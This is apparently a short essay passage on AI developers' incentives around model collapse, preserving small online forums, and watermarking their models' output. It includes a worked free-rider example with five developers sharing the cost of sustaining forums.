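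Developers who fear model collapse therefore have a reason to keep old web pages and filter new ones, but little reason to help a hernia forum survive. They already have years of posts about ordinary recoveries. They would need the forum when surgeons adopted a new kind of mesh, because no archive would contain patients' accounts of how it felt. Even then, a developer could pay one large platform for recent posts and let smaller forums close.

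Developers also have a stronger self-interested reason to watermark their models' output than to share the detectors. A developer can use its own key to keep its model's output out of the next training set without letting anyone else check a text.

Developers also share the benefits of independent forums, which weakens each one's incentive to pay for them. Suppose that sustaining these forums would cost $30 million a year and be worth $20 million a year to each of five developers. Together they would gain $70 million a year, but any one of them that paid the whole cost would lose $10 million, while its rivals used the same forums for free.
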